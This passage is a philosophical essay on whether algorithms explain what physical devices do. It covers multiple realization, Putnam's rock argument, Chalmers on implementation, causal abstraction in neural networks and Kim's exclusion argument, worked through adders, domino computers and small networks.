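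Sober sees no reason to reject an explanation because it contains the word "or". Applied to adders, his argument would be that a silicon adder given 1 and 3 returns 4 because of the laws of semiconductors, a relay adder because of electromagnetism, and a domino adder because of mechanics. Every adder is one of these three, so every adder given 1 and 3 returns 4. He points out that a law about water boiling above 100 °C also covers a long list of cases, such as 101 °C and 102 °C.

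Sober is right that "or" is not a problem in itself. The problem is the premise that every adder is one of the three, which becomes false once someone builds an adder that runs on marbles. He replies that our not yet knowing the full list is irrelevant to what physics could explain in principle. But even someone with unlimited time would have to complete the list by going through all possible devices and keeping the ones that add, so they would need the concept of addition that the list was supposed to replace.

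### Is an adder like jade?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim accepted multiple realization but drew the opposite conclusion, that if pain has many unrelated physical forms, it is no more a scientific kind than jade is. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. However many tests we ran on jadeite, we would learn little about nephrite, so there are laws about each mineral but none about jade as such. On similar grounds, Ruth Garrett Millikan argues in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (1999) that if psychological terms name properties with many physical forms, then human, ape, Martian and robot psychology must be different sciences.

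*Why is there anything except physics?* (Barry Loewer, 2009) takes its title from a question Fodor asked when defending himself against Kim. The question is fair, because if two systems have nothing relevant in common physically, it is puzzling that they go on behaving alike. This may be hard to explain for minds, but it is easy for adders, because engineers chose the parts to behave alike.

Facts about algorithms also carry over from one device to another in a way that facts about jade do not. Bubblesort makes n(n − 1)/2 swaps on a list of n items in reverse order, or 45 for ten items. Someone who counted the swaps on a relay machine could safely predict the number for one made of dominoes. Kim could answer that this is a theorem, not a law of nature, and that the facts we have to learn by experiment, such as how fast a machine runs or how it wears out, don't carry over. That is a good answer,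 and it means that a general science of adders would be mostly mathematics, while anyone who studied their breakdowns would have to take each technology separately.

It doesn't follow that every widely realized kind is like this. Sober, who criticizes the argument from multiple realization, points to fitness in evolutionary biology. Fitness has very different physical bases in different organisms, but biologists use it in models of altruism that would lose their generality if they described each physical basis separately.

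### Why one domino never falls

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagines a computer made of dominoes in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). A spring stands each domino up again shortly after it falls, so signals can travel along the rows repeatedly, split, join and go round in loops. The network tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone sets up 641 dominoes in the input stretch and tips over the first domino in the network. One loop tests whether the number is divisible by 2, another whether it is divisible by 3, and so on. If a loop finds a divisor, it sends a signal down a row called the divisor stretch.

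An observer who doesn't know what the network is for points to a domino in the divisor stretch and asks why it never falls. One true answer is that the domino before it never falls, but the observer could ask the same question about that domino. Hofstadter prefers the answer "Because 641 is prime."

The network only needs to try the nine primes up to 23. The product of two whole numbers above 25 is at least 26 × 26, or 676, which is more than 641. So if 641 had any divisors other than 1 and itself, one of them would be 25 or less, and one of the nine primes would divide it.

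| Prime | Largest multiple below 641 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 640 | 1 |
| 3 | 639 | 2 |
| 5 | 640 | 1 |
| 7 | 637 | 4 |
| 11 | 638 | 3 |
| 13 | 637 | 4 |
| 17 | 629 | 12 |
| 19 | 627 | 14 |
| 23 | 621 | 20 |

Every division leaves a remainder, so no loop sends a signal down the divisor stretch.

The table suggests a third answer, which Hofstadter doesn't discuss. The domino stays up because all nine divisions left a remainder. That is the algorithmic explanation, and the fact that 641 is prime explains why they all had to leave one. But if the builder forgot the loop for 7 and someone entered 623, which is 7 × 89, the divisor stretch would stay up even though 623 isn't prime. So Hofstadter goes too far when he suggests that primality may be the only explanation, because it explains the standing domino only together with what the network does.

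Deutsch reviewed the book for Physics World in *Going loopy over consciousness* (2007) and found the argument convincing. He called it "arbitrary and fallacious" to regard microphysical explanations as more fundamental than higher-level ones. He also complained that Hofstadter later abandons the argument by saying that consciousness can't push matter around, because physical law alone determines what matter does. Deutsch replied that physical laws can't push anything either, since they are only predictions and explanations. That is true of laws, but dominoes, unlike the primality of 641, do push things.

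Whether Hofstadter's "because" names a cause depends on what we take it to refer to. Adding one domino to the input makes 642, which is even, so the divisor stretch falls. Adding two makes 643, which is prime, so it stays up. On Woodward's interventionism, then, the number of dominoes in the input is a cause of what happens in the divisor stretch, and whether that number is prime is at least a candidate cause. But nobody can intervene on the fact that 641 is prime. Woodward allows some physically impossible interventions, but a 641 with extra divisors is mathematically impossible, and it is hard to say what else would be different if there were one. The fact that 641 is prime is a mathematical reason why the divisor stretch stays up with this input. Kim argues separately, in his exclusion argument, that the falling dominoes leave nothing for any higher-level property to cause.

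### What no device can do

Mathematics can also explain why computers fail at certain tasks, as André Curtis-Trudel (2023) describes in *Mathematical Explanation in Computer Science*. The most famous case is the halting problem. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever.

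Suppose there were such a checker. We could then write a program D that reads another program's text and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D runs forever if the checker outputs yes and stops if it outputs no. If we give D its own text, D does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts D will do. The checker is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

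One practical consequence of this result is that nobody can write a perfect compiler. A compiler translates programs from one language to another, and a good one also shortens them. A perfect one would always find the shortest program that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. For a program that never stops, the shortest equivalent is a single instruction that jumps back to itself, so a perfect compiler would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

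Curtis-Trudel compares such cases to the bridges of Königsberg. Nobody made a round trip that crossed each of the city's seven bridges exactly once, because every part of the city had an odd number of bridges and such a trip needs an even number in each part. Different laws of force would not have helped a walker, and they would not help the author of a compiler. Curtis-Trudel therefore considers these explanations mathematical, not causal.

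They also hold for very different machines. Turing's proof concerns an idealized device that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an endless tape. A modern processor is organized differently, but given enough memory each could simulate the other, so a checker for one would give us a checker for both. The same is true of quantum computers and of people with pencil and paper. A perfect predictor could show that a particular checker will fail on a particular program, but no number of such predictions would show that all checkers must fail.

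The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. A machine with limited memory and no outside input has a finite number of possible states, so we can check whether it ever stops by running it until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, after which it will repeat itself forever. A 6502 can address 65,536 bytes of memory, which can hold about 10¹⁵⁷⁸²⁶ different patterns, so this check may be hopeless in practice, though a larger computer could do it in principle.

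Curtis-Trudel replies that limited memory is an accident of the world computers are in, while the theorem is about what their basic operations can achieve. This is reasonable, but it means that the theorem explains why no single checking program would work for every program, however much memory we gave it. If a particular laptop can't tell whether a particular program will stop, the reason may just be that it ran out of time.

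### Two black boxes

Daniel Dennett's fable *Two Black Boxes* (2010) began as an impromptu response to Kim's 1990 talk. A copper wire connects two large boxes. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. In billions of trials, button *a* makes the red light flash and button *b* makes the green one flash. Scientists tap the wire and find that each press sends a different pattern of 10,000 bits. If they alter a pattern, the amber light nearly always comes on.

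They open box B and find an ordinary computer with a huge program. They can follow any pattern through billions of operations to the light it turns on, and no step is mysterious. Box A contains a computer of another make with a different program, and they can follow that too. But they can't say what the red patterns have in common. To find out which light a new pattern will turn on, they have to work through everything B would do with it. They also find that about once in a billion trials a button produces the wrong color.

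Then the builders, Al and Bo, turn up. Each had spent years filling a computer with facts about the world. Button *a* makes box A choose a statement that is true according to its database and send it as English text in a standard character code. Button *b* makes it send a false one. Box B translates the sentence into its own internal language and checks it against its own database. It flashes red for a truth, green for a falsehood and amber for anything that isn't a proper English sentence. Anyone can now write a new pattern that makes box B flash red, for example by encoding "Whales don't fly". The rare wrong colors presumably occur where the databases disagree.

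Some philosophers in the story object that red isn't quite the same as truth, because some of what Al and Bo put in the boxes has turned out to be false. A red pattern might be better defined as a fairly short English sentence that is true according to box B, but this definition still refers to meaning. Dennett accepts that an enormously complicated description of the bits would also pick out the red patterns, but he doesn't think it could replace the compact explanation in terms of meaning.

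This is a good reply to Sober, who distinguishes describing a pattern from explaining it. He allows that physics may have no useful description of what the different realizations share. If someone asks what pineapples and prime numbers have in common, he says, it is a joke to answer that each is one or the other. But he thinks physics could still explain everything that the higher-level sciences do. In the fable, the scientists have a physical explanation of every flash, but they still can't explain why two machines with different programs agree billions of times. To explain that, they need to know that both databases describe the same world. A complete physical history of Al and Bo would contain this fact, but the scientists would have to recognize it.

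The fable supports higher-level explanations in general more strongly than it supports algorithmic ones. The scientists had already followed both programs operation by operation, which didn't help because they didn't know what the bits meant.

### What a computer could replace

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes turns multiple realization into a test in *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm* (2026). An organ runs an algorithm if a computer with the right connections could replace it. Byrnes estimates that about 0.2% of the neurons in the human central nervous system, mostly some 200 million cells in the retinas, handle physical or chemical input and output, such as detecting light or making muscles contract. He claims that someone could in principle remove the other 99.8% and link the remaining cells by radio to a fast enough computer with the right program, and the person would be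 just as competent. A computer couldn't replace 99.8% of the spleen this way, nor could it produce stomach acid or carry oxygen into the blood.

Nobody can carry out this experiment on a brain, and nobody knows the brain's program, so the experiment mainly clarifies Byrnes's claim. It is more practical with chips. A faster processor that emulates a 6502 could be plugged into the old chip's socket, and the rest of the computer would work as before, but no program could replace the power supply.

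A commenter on the post objected that Byrnes hadn't clearly defined "algorithm", and gave the example of a knotted wire whose surface repels itself. As it untangles, the wire in a sense finds a series of moves that undo the knot. Elsewhere in the discussion, Byrnes defines an algorithm as an information-processing task, something that Turing's idealized machine could do. By that definition, whether the wire is running an algorithm seems to depend on what we want from it. A computer could replace the wire if we wanted a list of moves, but not if we wanted a straight piece of wire.

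Another commenter pointed out that engineers usually start with an algorithm and then build a machine to run it, whereas brains evolved. Byrnes replied that eyes evolved too, but we still understand them through the principles of lenses and image capture. He expects textbooks on algorithms, together with the biology, to explain brains in the same way.

A more serious limitation of the test is that a successful replacement reveals very little about how the original worked. The reader with the knotted wire also imagined a brain that used a quantum method which an ordinary computer could reproduce only with 100,000 times as much work. A fast enough computer could still replace that brain. Similarly, a circuit that looks up each answer in a list of sixteen could replace the two-bit adder that works column by column, and nobody who checked only the final outputs could tell which was in the machine.

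## When does a device really run an algorithm?

Suppose someone explains an adder's output of 4 by saying that the units column produced a carry. This is true if the adder works column by column, but false if it looks up its answers. An algorithm can therefore explain what a chip does only if the chip really runs it. Philosophers say that a device "implements" an algorithm that it really runs, but they disagree about what implementation requires.

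The simplest definition is the simple mapping account. As *Computation in Context* (2024) defines it, a device implements an algorithm if we can match its physical states with the algorithm's states so that whenever the algorithm goes from one state to another, the device goes between the matching physical states. The definition suits many kinds of computer, including the two-bit adder, where we match 5 V with 1 and 0.2 V with 0. But it puts no limit on how we match the states.

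### A rock that adds 5 and 7

In *How Computation Explains*, the philosopher Andrew Richmond uses a rock to show how much this allows. The rock is in a slightly different physical state each second. If we let its state in the first second stand for 5, the next for 7 and the third for 12, the rock has added 5 and 7. If its next sum also contains a 5, we let another state stand for 5 too.

In 1988 Putnam turned this kind of matching into a proof that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state comes next. The philosopher David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the proof step by step. Take an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock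 slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Divide the seven minutes into seven stages, s₁ to s₇, and define two new physical states:

a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

The rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input, over any length of time. The philosopher John Searle made a similar but less detailed claim that, under some interpretation, the molecules in his wall were running WordStar, an early word processor.

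If these arguments are right, "It adds its inputs" is true of both the 6502 and the rock, so it can't explain why only the 6502 is useful for arithmetic. The chip would also be running every other algorithm. Richmond points out that it would then be pointless for scientists to argue about which of two computations a brain performs, since the brain would trivially perform both.

One objection is that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" isn't a genuine physical state. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection, because nobody has found an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule out such combinations. He seems right not to, since a carry of 1 also covers a list of physically unrelated cases, even within a single chip.

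### States that never occurred

Chalmers instead thinks the mistake is to count a device as implementing the automaton just because b followed a each time on that particular day. To implement it, the device must be such that it would go to state b if it were in state a, however it got there.

The rock fails this test in two ways. If a truck had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state that was neither a nor b. The automaton's table may also include states that didn't come up, such as a C that leads to D, and Putnam's method doesn't match these with anything in the rock. Adding 1 and 3 uses one of the adder's sixteen possible pairs of inputs, and a real adder would have given the right answer for the other fifteen too.

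Putnam did argue that a caused b. He said that a mathematically omniscient being could deduce the rock's later states from its state at one moment, the laws of nature, and everything that reached the rock from outside in the following minutes. Chalmers objects that the last premise is illegitimate, because it is no surprise that we can deduce what happens in the next minute from premises that already include what happens then.

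Chalmers then finds a way around this objection. Suppose the rock contains a clock (any part that reliably goes through a fixed sequence of states) and a dial (any part that stays wherever it is set). With the dial in position 1, we match the clock states with A, B, A and so on. With the dial in position 2, we start from a state that the first sequence never reached, such as C, and continue from there. Every rule in the automaton's table now holds, including the rules for states that never came up. So anything with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers accepts this result but concludes that such automata are too simple to be interesting, because they can only follow a fixed sequence of states.

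An adder takes inputs, which makes Putnam's argument harder to apply but doesn't block it. Chalmers imagines a box that outputs 0 whatever its input, and gives it a dial and a memory that records every input so far. We can then match each possible record with the state that some other automaton would be in after the same inputs. By this standard, the box implements an automaton that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 regardless. In the same way, a lookup adder with a record of its inputs would implement column addition.

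Chalmers excludes such cases by requiring a state to have several components, each in its own region of the device. The rules must hold for every combination of the components' values. Column addition has a component for the carry, so a device that runs it must have a region that holds the carry and has the right effect whatever the other regions contain. The lookup adder has no such region.

Chalmers admits two problems with this definition. A device in which each component copies the whole previous state of all the components would still count as an implementation. With three components, such a device would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps, so nobody will ever build one. The definition may also exclude too much. Many computers move data from one part of memory to another as space becomes available, so a variable in a program need not have a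 region of its own.

In *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, Paul Schweizer rejects the whole approach and defends the simple mapping account. He describes a person who works out 2 + 1 = 3 by drawing the tape of a Turing machine after each step. The result is eleven rows of digits, none of which causes the next, but it is still a computation. In another example, Searle follows a rulebook but carries out each step only if a coin comes up heads, and it happens to come up heads every time. Schweizer is right that a computation took place in both cases. However, anyone predicting Searle's next calculation should expect him to stop partway. To predict what a device would do with other inputs, we need to know that it generally runs the algorithm, not just that it performed a computation once.

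In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Mark Bishop (2002) also makes a weaker claim than Putnam did. He argues that every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton's run, meaning the sequence of states the automaton goes through on one occasion. This matters for the dispute about minds Bishop was addressing, but it matters less for explanation, because a trace is like the log of the adder's voltages, and we can't use it to work out what 1 + 2 would have given.

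Schweizer also argues that if a device has even two possible interpretations, there is no fact about which computation it is really performing. A circuit that computes "or" computes "and" if we swap the meanings of 0 and 1. Chalmers replies that a device can implement several algorithms at once, and that whether it implements a given one is an objective question. His view seems to describe the 6502's adder better, since the adder does both signed and unsigned addition with the same voltages but does not run a chess algorithm.

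### Intervening on the device and on the algorithm

Chalmers requires the causal relations in the device to mirror the structure of the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the mathematics of causation to define this mirroring.

They describe both the device and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that determines its value from the values of other variables. To run the model, we start with the inputs and work out the remaining variables in turn. A hard intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value, so the variable no longer depends on anything else.

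The example algorithm is a circuit of three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. The first gate compares inputs A₁ and A₂ and outputs B₁. The second compares A₃ and A₄ and outputs B₂. The third compares B₁ and B₂ and outputs C. If the inputs are 1, 1, 0 and 1, then B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and C is 0. If we intervene to hold B₂ at 1, C becomes 1. Psychologists use a similar task in which the subject sees two pairs of pictures and has to judge whether the pairs are either both matched or both mismatched. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not succeeded.

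Let L be the causal model of the device and H the causal model of the algorithm. We need two translations. One, τ, turns states of L into states of H, and the other, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. The condition is that

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that has a translation. On the left, we intervene on the device, let it run and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first, carry it out on the algorithm and run that. Both routes must lead to the same state. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same condition in words, as intervening and then abstracting having the same result as abstracting and then intervening. When such a translation exists, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the device.

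Putnam's rock satisfies the equation when the intervention is to do nothing. If we put the rock into state a some other way, we have no reason to expect b.

### A small network, worked by hand

Geiger and colleagues show that a small neural network implements the three-gate circuit. The network has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, two rows of four units each, h₁ to h₄ and u₁ to u₄, and one output, y. To get each row, we multiply the previous row by a matrix of weights and replace any negative result with 0.

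| Row of the matrix | W₁ (inputs to h) | W₂ (h to u) | W₃ (u to y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1, −1 | −1, 1, 0, 1 | −0.99 |
| 4 | 0, 0, −1, 1 | −1, 1, 0, 1 | −0.99 |

Written out, the first matrix gives

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

The second gives

u₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), u₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂),

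u₃ = h₁ + h₂, u₄ = h₃ + h₄,

and the third gives

y = max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 0.99u₃ − 0.99u₄).

The translation sets B₁ to 1 if h₁ and h₂ are equal and to 0 otherwise, and it sets B₂ in the same way from h₃ and h₄. It sets C to 1 if y is 0 and to 0 if y is positive. The units u₁ to u₄ don't correspond to anything in the circuit.

If all four inputs are 0, every unit is 0, so y is 0 and the translation gives B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1 and C = 1, as it should. Now suppose we keep the inputs at 0 but hold h₁ at 1 and h₂ at 0, the values they would have if x₁ were 1 and x₂ were 0. Then u₁ and u₃ are 1, u₂ and u₄ are 0, and y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01.

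| | B₁ | B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene on the network, run it, then translate | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set B₁ to 0 in the circuit, then run it | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With inputs of 0 and 1, the sum h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and the same is true of h₃ + h₄ and the second pair. The output depends only on these two sums, so three cases cover all the inputs. If both sums are 0, y is 0. If one is 0 and the other is 1, y is 0.01. If both are 1, u₁ and u₂ are 0, the total is −1.98, and y is 0. So y is 0 exactly when B₁ and B₂ are equal. If the weight of 0.99 were 1 instead, y would be 0 in every case.

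The one exception is when we hold both h₁ and h₂ at 1. They are then equal, so B₁ should be 1 and, according to the circuit, so should C. But y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which translates as 0. No input puts the network in this state, and Geiger and colleagues consider only states that some input can produce. Engineers make a similar exception for the 6502 when they assign no digital value to a pin at 1.4 V.

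*Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the general theory, divides such translations into three operations. We ignore some variables (such as u₁ to u₄), combine others (such as h₁ and h₂), and merge some of their values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both count as a mismatch. Engineers do the same when they describe transistors as gates.

### What the carry wire does

The same test gives a surprising result for the two-bit adder. In the column addition children learn, the carry affects only the next column. If we add 1 and 0 but intervene to make the units column carry a 1, the units digit is still 1 and the twos digit becomes 1, so the answer is 3.

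Wire c1 represents this carry in the circuit. When an engineer holds c1 at 5 V during the same sum, the wire raises s1, as expected, but it also closes a switch that pulls the units digit s0 down. The output is 010, or 2. The two results differ, so under this translation the circuit doesn't run the schoolroom version of column addition.

The adder runs a close relative of the schoolroom algorithm. The circuit works out the carry first, then makes the units digit 1 if at least one of the two digits is 1 and there is no carry. The two versions give the same answer to every sum, so we can't tell them apart by their outputs. We can find the schoolroom version in the circuit if we fix the value of c1 only on the branch that leads to the second column. Which algorithm the adder runs therefore depends partly on which interventions we allow.

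### Which translations to allow

Hand-made circuits often have one wire for each variable, but trained neural networks usually don't. *Causal Abstraction* gives a simple example in which a model computes "and" for two inputs but stores them as two numbers rotated by 20 degrees. When the inputs are 1 and 0, the stored numbers are about 0.94 and −0.34, and when both inputs are 1, they are about 1.28 and 0.60. Each stored number depends on both inputs. If we rotate the numbers back, we recover the original inputs, and the model is an ordinary "and" gate.

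Geiger and colleagues therefore allow us to re-express the device's variables before grouping them. They report that a network trained on the matching task had no separate groups of units for the two comparisons, but that they could find the comparisons by rotating the variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) adds that the network's representation of whether each pair matched could not be broken down into representations of the separate items.

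But once we allow this, we have to decide where to stop. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit with the same four inputs. Its wire D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches. D₂ depends on all four inputs and already carries the final answer, which the output copies. No wire represents whether the second pair matches, but we can calculate it as XNOR(D₁, D₂). With this translation, the second circuit also implements the three-gate algorithm. To set B₁ to 0, we have to hold D₁ at 0 and rewire D₂ so that it is 1 exactly when A₃ and A₄ differ.

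This is hard to accept, because D₁ has no effect on the output. We could cut it and the circuit would still give the right answers, whereas in the three-gate circuit the output depends on B₁.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a much more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If we allow any translation, every neural network implements every algorithm for the task it performs, given five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, like strings of text. No layer may lose information about the input. Every layer must have some state that leads to each possible output. The network must be large enough to fit the algorithm, with its parts in a suitable order. The network must also solve the task.

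The first four assumptions are fairly mild, and they indicate why the result holds. If a layer retains everything about the input, the translation can recover the input and compute the values of the algorithm's variables. If the layer can also produce any output, the translation can select a state that gives the answer the algorithm requires after an intervention. The translation is then doing the computing, much as Richmond does when he decides which state of the rock stands for 12.

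The theorem shows only that such translations exist. Sutter and colleagues also tried to find them by training a second network to translate. They scored each translation by how often the first network, after an intervention, gave the answer the algorithm predicted. On the matching task, a translator with enough capacity scored over 80% when the first network had random weights.

They then tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. If a prompt describes Juana and Kristi finding a mango and Kristi giving it to someone, the model should predict "Juana" as the recipient. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The two smallest models never learned the task, but complex translations matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, with random weights. So in practice, even the assumption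 that the network solves the task made little difference to whether a match could be found.

Geiger and colleagues stress that these translations are hard to find. Sutter and colleagues tested three algorithms on the matching task, and this was true of only one, where the score stayed around 50%. For the other two, the more powerful translations came close to perfect scores on the trained network.

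One remedy is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. On the largest language model, these scored close to perfect only when training was complete, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance. This suggests the translations were detecting something in the model, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. Linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have partly learned the task themselves. Researchers have also found small networks that store information in a non-linear form, which a linear translation would miss.

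Another possibility is to penalize complexity, so that a complicated translation is preferred to a simple one only if its score is better by more than the penalty. Nobody has found a principled way to set the size of the penalty. Researchers had the same argument about probes, small networks trained to read information out of larger ones, and never settled it.

A more promising remedy is to test a translation on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translator on one set of names and tested it on another, its score was low. Geiger and colleagues make this kind of test central to their answer. They accept that a device implements an algorithm under any translation, but not that the algorithm then explains much. If we think a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we expect her to solve it with arrows too. An algorithm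 that we found only through a contrived translation gives us no reason to expect success on new cases.

This position is reasonable, but it means that implementation in the minimal sense can't support an explanation by itself. The difficulty is smaller for the 6502 than for a trained network or a brain, because the chip's designers gave most variables their own wires. We can therefore require translations to group wires and voltages without any further mixing, and under that rule the lookup adder doesn't count as a column adder. At the other extreme, a full physical model always passes the test trivially because, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes, any circuit is a causal abstraction of itself.

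### What the device is for

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account starts from the idea that some things have functions. A heart is for pumping blood and a coffee maker is for making coffee, but a planet isn't for anything. On this view, a physical computing system is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate states according to a rule that doesn't depend on what the states are made of. Piccinini calls such states medium-independent. A bit, for example, can be a voltage or a fallen domino.

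Computing mechanisms have parts that are computing mechanisms too. A processor contains registers, and registers contain logic gates. For Piccinini, logic gates are the smallest computing parts, because he doesn't count a single transistor as computing anything. We can still explain how a gate works in terms of its transistors, but that explanation is not computational.

On this account, the rock doesn't add, because adding is not its function, however we match its states with numbers. Piccinini ties functions to the goals of organisms, including the people who build and use machines. An exact copy of a 6502 that formed by chance would therefore have no function until someone used it, though it would respond to every input as the original does. But the chip's origin seems irrelevant to why its output was 4. Function also doesn't settle which algorithm an adder runs. The column adder and the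 lookup adder are both for adding, so we would still have to look at their parts.

Piccinini holds that we reach the computational description by leaving out physical details. The philosophers Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Oron Shagrir object that a description that merely leaves out details becomes redundant once we know them. Their objection is close to the reductionist's view of the perfect predictor. But a shorter description can be useful because of what it leaves out, as the description of the peg's dimensions is in Putnam's example. The objection succeeds only if a good explanation has to contain facts that are missing from the full physical account.

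### Explaining without defining computation

Richmond doubts that we need to know what computation is to use it in explanations. Scientists often borrow tools from other fields. They have described traffic jams with the equations for fluids, and hospital teams have copied Formula 1 pit crews when moving patients from surgery to intensive care. Nobody needs to decide whether traffic is really a fluid to use those equations. Richmond thinks that neuroscientists use algorithms in the same way, because algorithms are good for describing the steps between a stimulus and a response.

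Richmond argues that we shouldn't describe the rock as adding, since a scientific model needs more than the existence of some mapping. A neuroscientist who defended a model of memory by saying that it had some mapping to the brain "would be laughed out of the lab meeting". What counts as a good mapping depends on what scientists already know about which parts of the brain have which effects.

Richmond's view describes what scientists do well, and engineers built the 6502 without first settling on a definition of computation. But Richmond also says that a computational explanation should capture the causal structure behind a device's abilities. Testing whether "add and carry" captures the causal structure of a particular adder will involve holding the carry wire high and seeing what happens. Richmond has removed the question of which objects are computers, but the question of which algorithm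 a given device runs remains much as it was.

*Computational Implementation* (2016) proposes keeping the concept of implementation but giving up on defining it in simpler terms. Few interesting concepts have such definitions, and people use "cause" and "knowledge" without them.

### "It isn't doing X, it's only doing Y"

People often say that a machine isn't really doing something impressive, only something simpler. The forum post *The algorithm isn’t doing X, it’s just doing Y* argues that such claims are empty if the two tasks reduce to each other. X reduces to Y if any machine that does Y can help another machine do X, and the two machines together don't use much more time, energy or other resources than the first alone.

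Multiplying and squaring are a good example. A machine that multiplies can square a number by multiplying it by itself. A machine that squares can also multiply, since

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2.

For 3 and 4, this gives (49 − 9 − 16) / 2 = 12. By the post's criterion, there is no point in asking whether a machine that can do both is really multiplying or only squaring.

The post applies this to computers in general. A navigation app lights up pixels, and we say that it finds the shortest route because someone who wants a route can use the pixels to get one with very little extra work. The author concedes that, in one sense, a computer changes voltages but doesn't multiply matrices. But the author thinks that once we accept that it multiplies matrices, we have no reason to deny that it predicts pixels or recognizes dogs.

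Several readers objected. One pointed out that tasks rarely reduce to each other completely. A game engine, for example, can draw convincing light without simulating how light travels. For ordinary scenes, it hardly matters whether we call the engine a light simulator, but someone who relied on that description would make bad predictions about unusual reflective materials. Another reader noted that people once expected a machine that played chess to be good at strategic thinking in general, but chess programs weren't. The moves were poor evidence of how the machine worked inside, which was what people wanted to know.

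These objections seem right, because the criterion compares tasks, not ways of doing them. The column adder and the lookup adder do the same task, so we can't use the criterion to tell which of them carries. It is more useful against the rock, because it requires the extra work to be small, and anyone who wants to use the rock to add 5 and 7 must already know the answer to choose which of its states stands for 12.

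## Can an algorithm be a cause?

If an engineer holds the adder's carry wire at 5 V during the sum 1 + 0, the answer changes. By Woodward's interventionism, this makes the carry a cause of the answer. But the engineer only changed a voltage, and the new output can be derived from that voltage using the laws of semiconductor physics, without the concept of carrying. The fact that the voltage counted as a carry may therefore have had no effect on the answer.

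Kim's exclusion argument makes this worry precise. Kim was writing about minds, but the argument applies to chips too. In the sum 1 + 3, wire n2 drops to 0.2 V when wires c1 and p1 are both high. The algorithmic description also offers a cause, which is that the units column carried a 1. For this event, the premises are:

1. The drop on n2 has a sufficient physical cause, namely the voltages on c1 and p1 in a circuit of this layout.
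2. Being a carry is not the same property as being at a certain voltage, since in other adders a carry is a current in a coil or a falling row of dominoes.
3. Effects do not regularly have two separate causes when one would have been enough.

If all three are true, the carry did not cause the drop. The same reasoning applies to every other wire, so the algorithm causes nothing.

The premise about double causes is plausible because double causes are normally coincidences. Two engineers might ground the same wire at the same instant, and its voltage would then have two sufficient causes. If the carry were a cause alongside the voltage, every addition on every chip would involve a double cause.

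The conclusion is alarming when applied to minds. The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Downward Causation*, quotes Fodor as saying that if his wanting something is not literally responsible for his reaching for it, then "it's the end of the world". The same conclusion about an adder would alarm nobody, but anyone who says that a chip returned 4 because it carried a 1 would have to withdraw the "because", or at least explain it differently.

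### One cause with two names

According to *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023), Kim took it for granted that there are mental causes, and therefore rejected the view that mental properties are irreducible to physical ones. One could likewise say of the adder that the carry in the units column and a voltage above 1 V on wire c1 are the same property, so there is only one cause.

This works well for one wire on one chip, where measuring c1 and checking whether the units column carried establish the same fact. But "carry" would then name a different property in each kind of adder, just as Kim thought that "jade" names two minerals. We could still explain why this wire dropped, but we could no longer give one causal explanation of why all the adders behave alike.

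### A gate that reads 3.1 volts as high

The philosopher Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that causes should be proportional to their effects, containing enough detail to account for the effect and no more. His example, as *Proportionality* (2021) describes it, is a pigeon called Sophie who has learned to peck only at red targets. When she pecks at a scarlet target, we could say that its being red caused the peck or that its being scarlet did. Yablo thinks that red is at least the better answer, since Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red too. He also makes the stronger claim that the target's being scarlet did not cause the peck.

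The simplest gate in the adder is a single switch with a pull-up, whose output goes low when the input is above 1 V. Suppose the input is at 3.1 V.

| Input | Output | Is the input exactly 3.1 V? | Is the input high? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 V | low | yes | yes |
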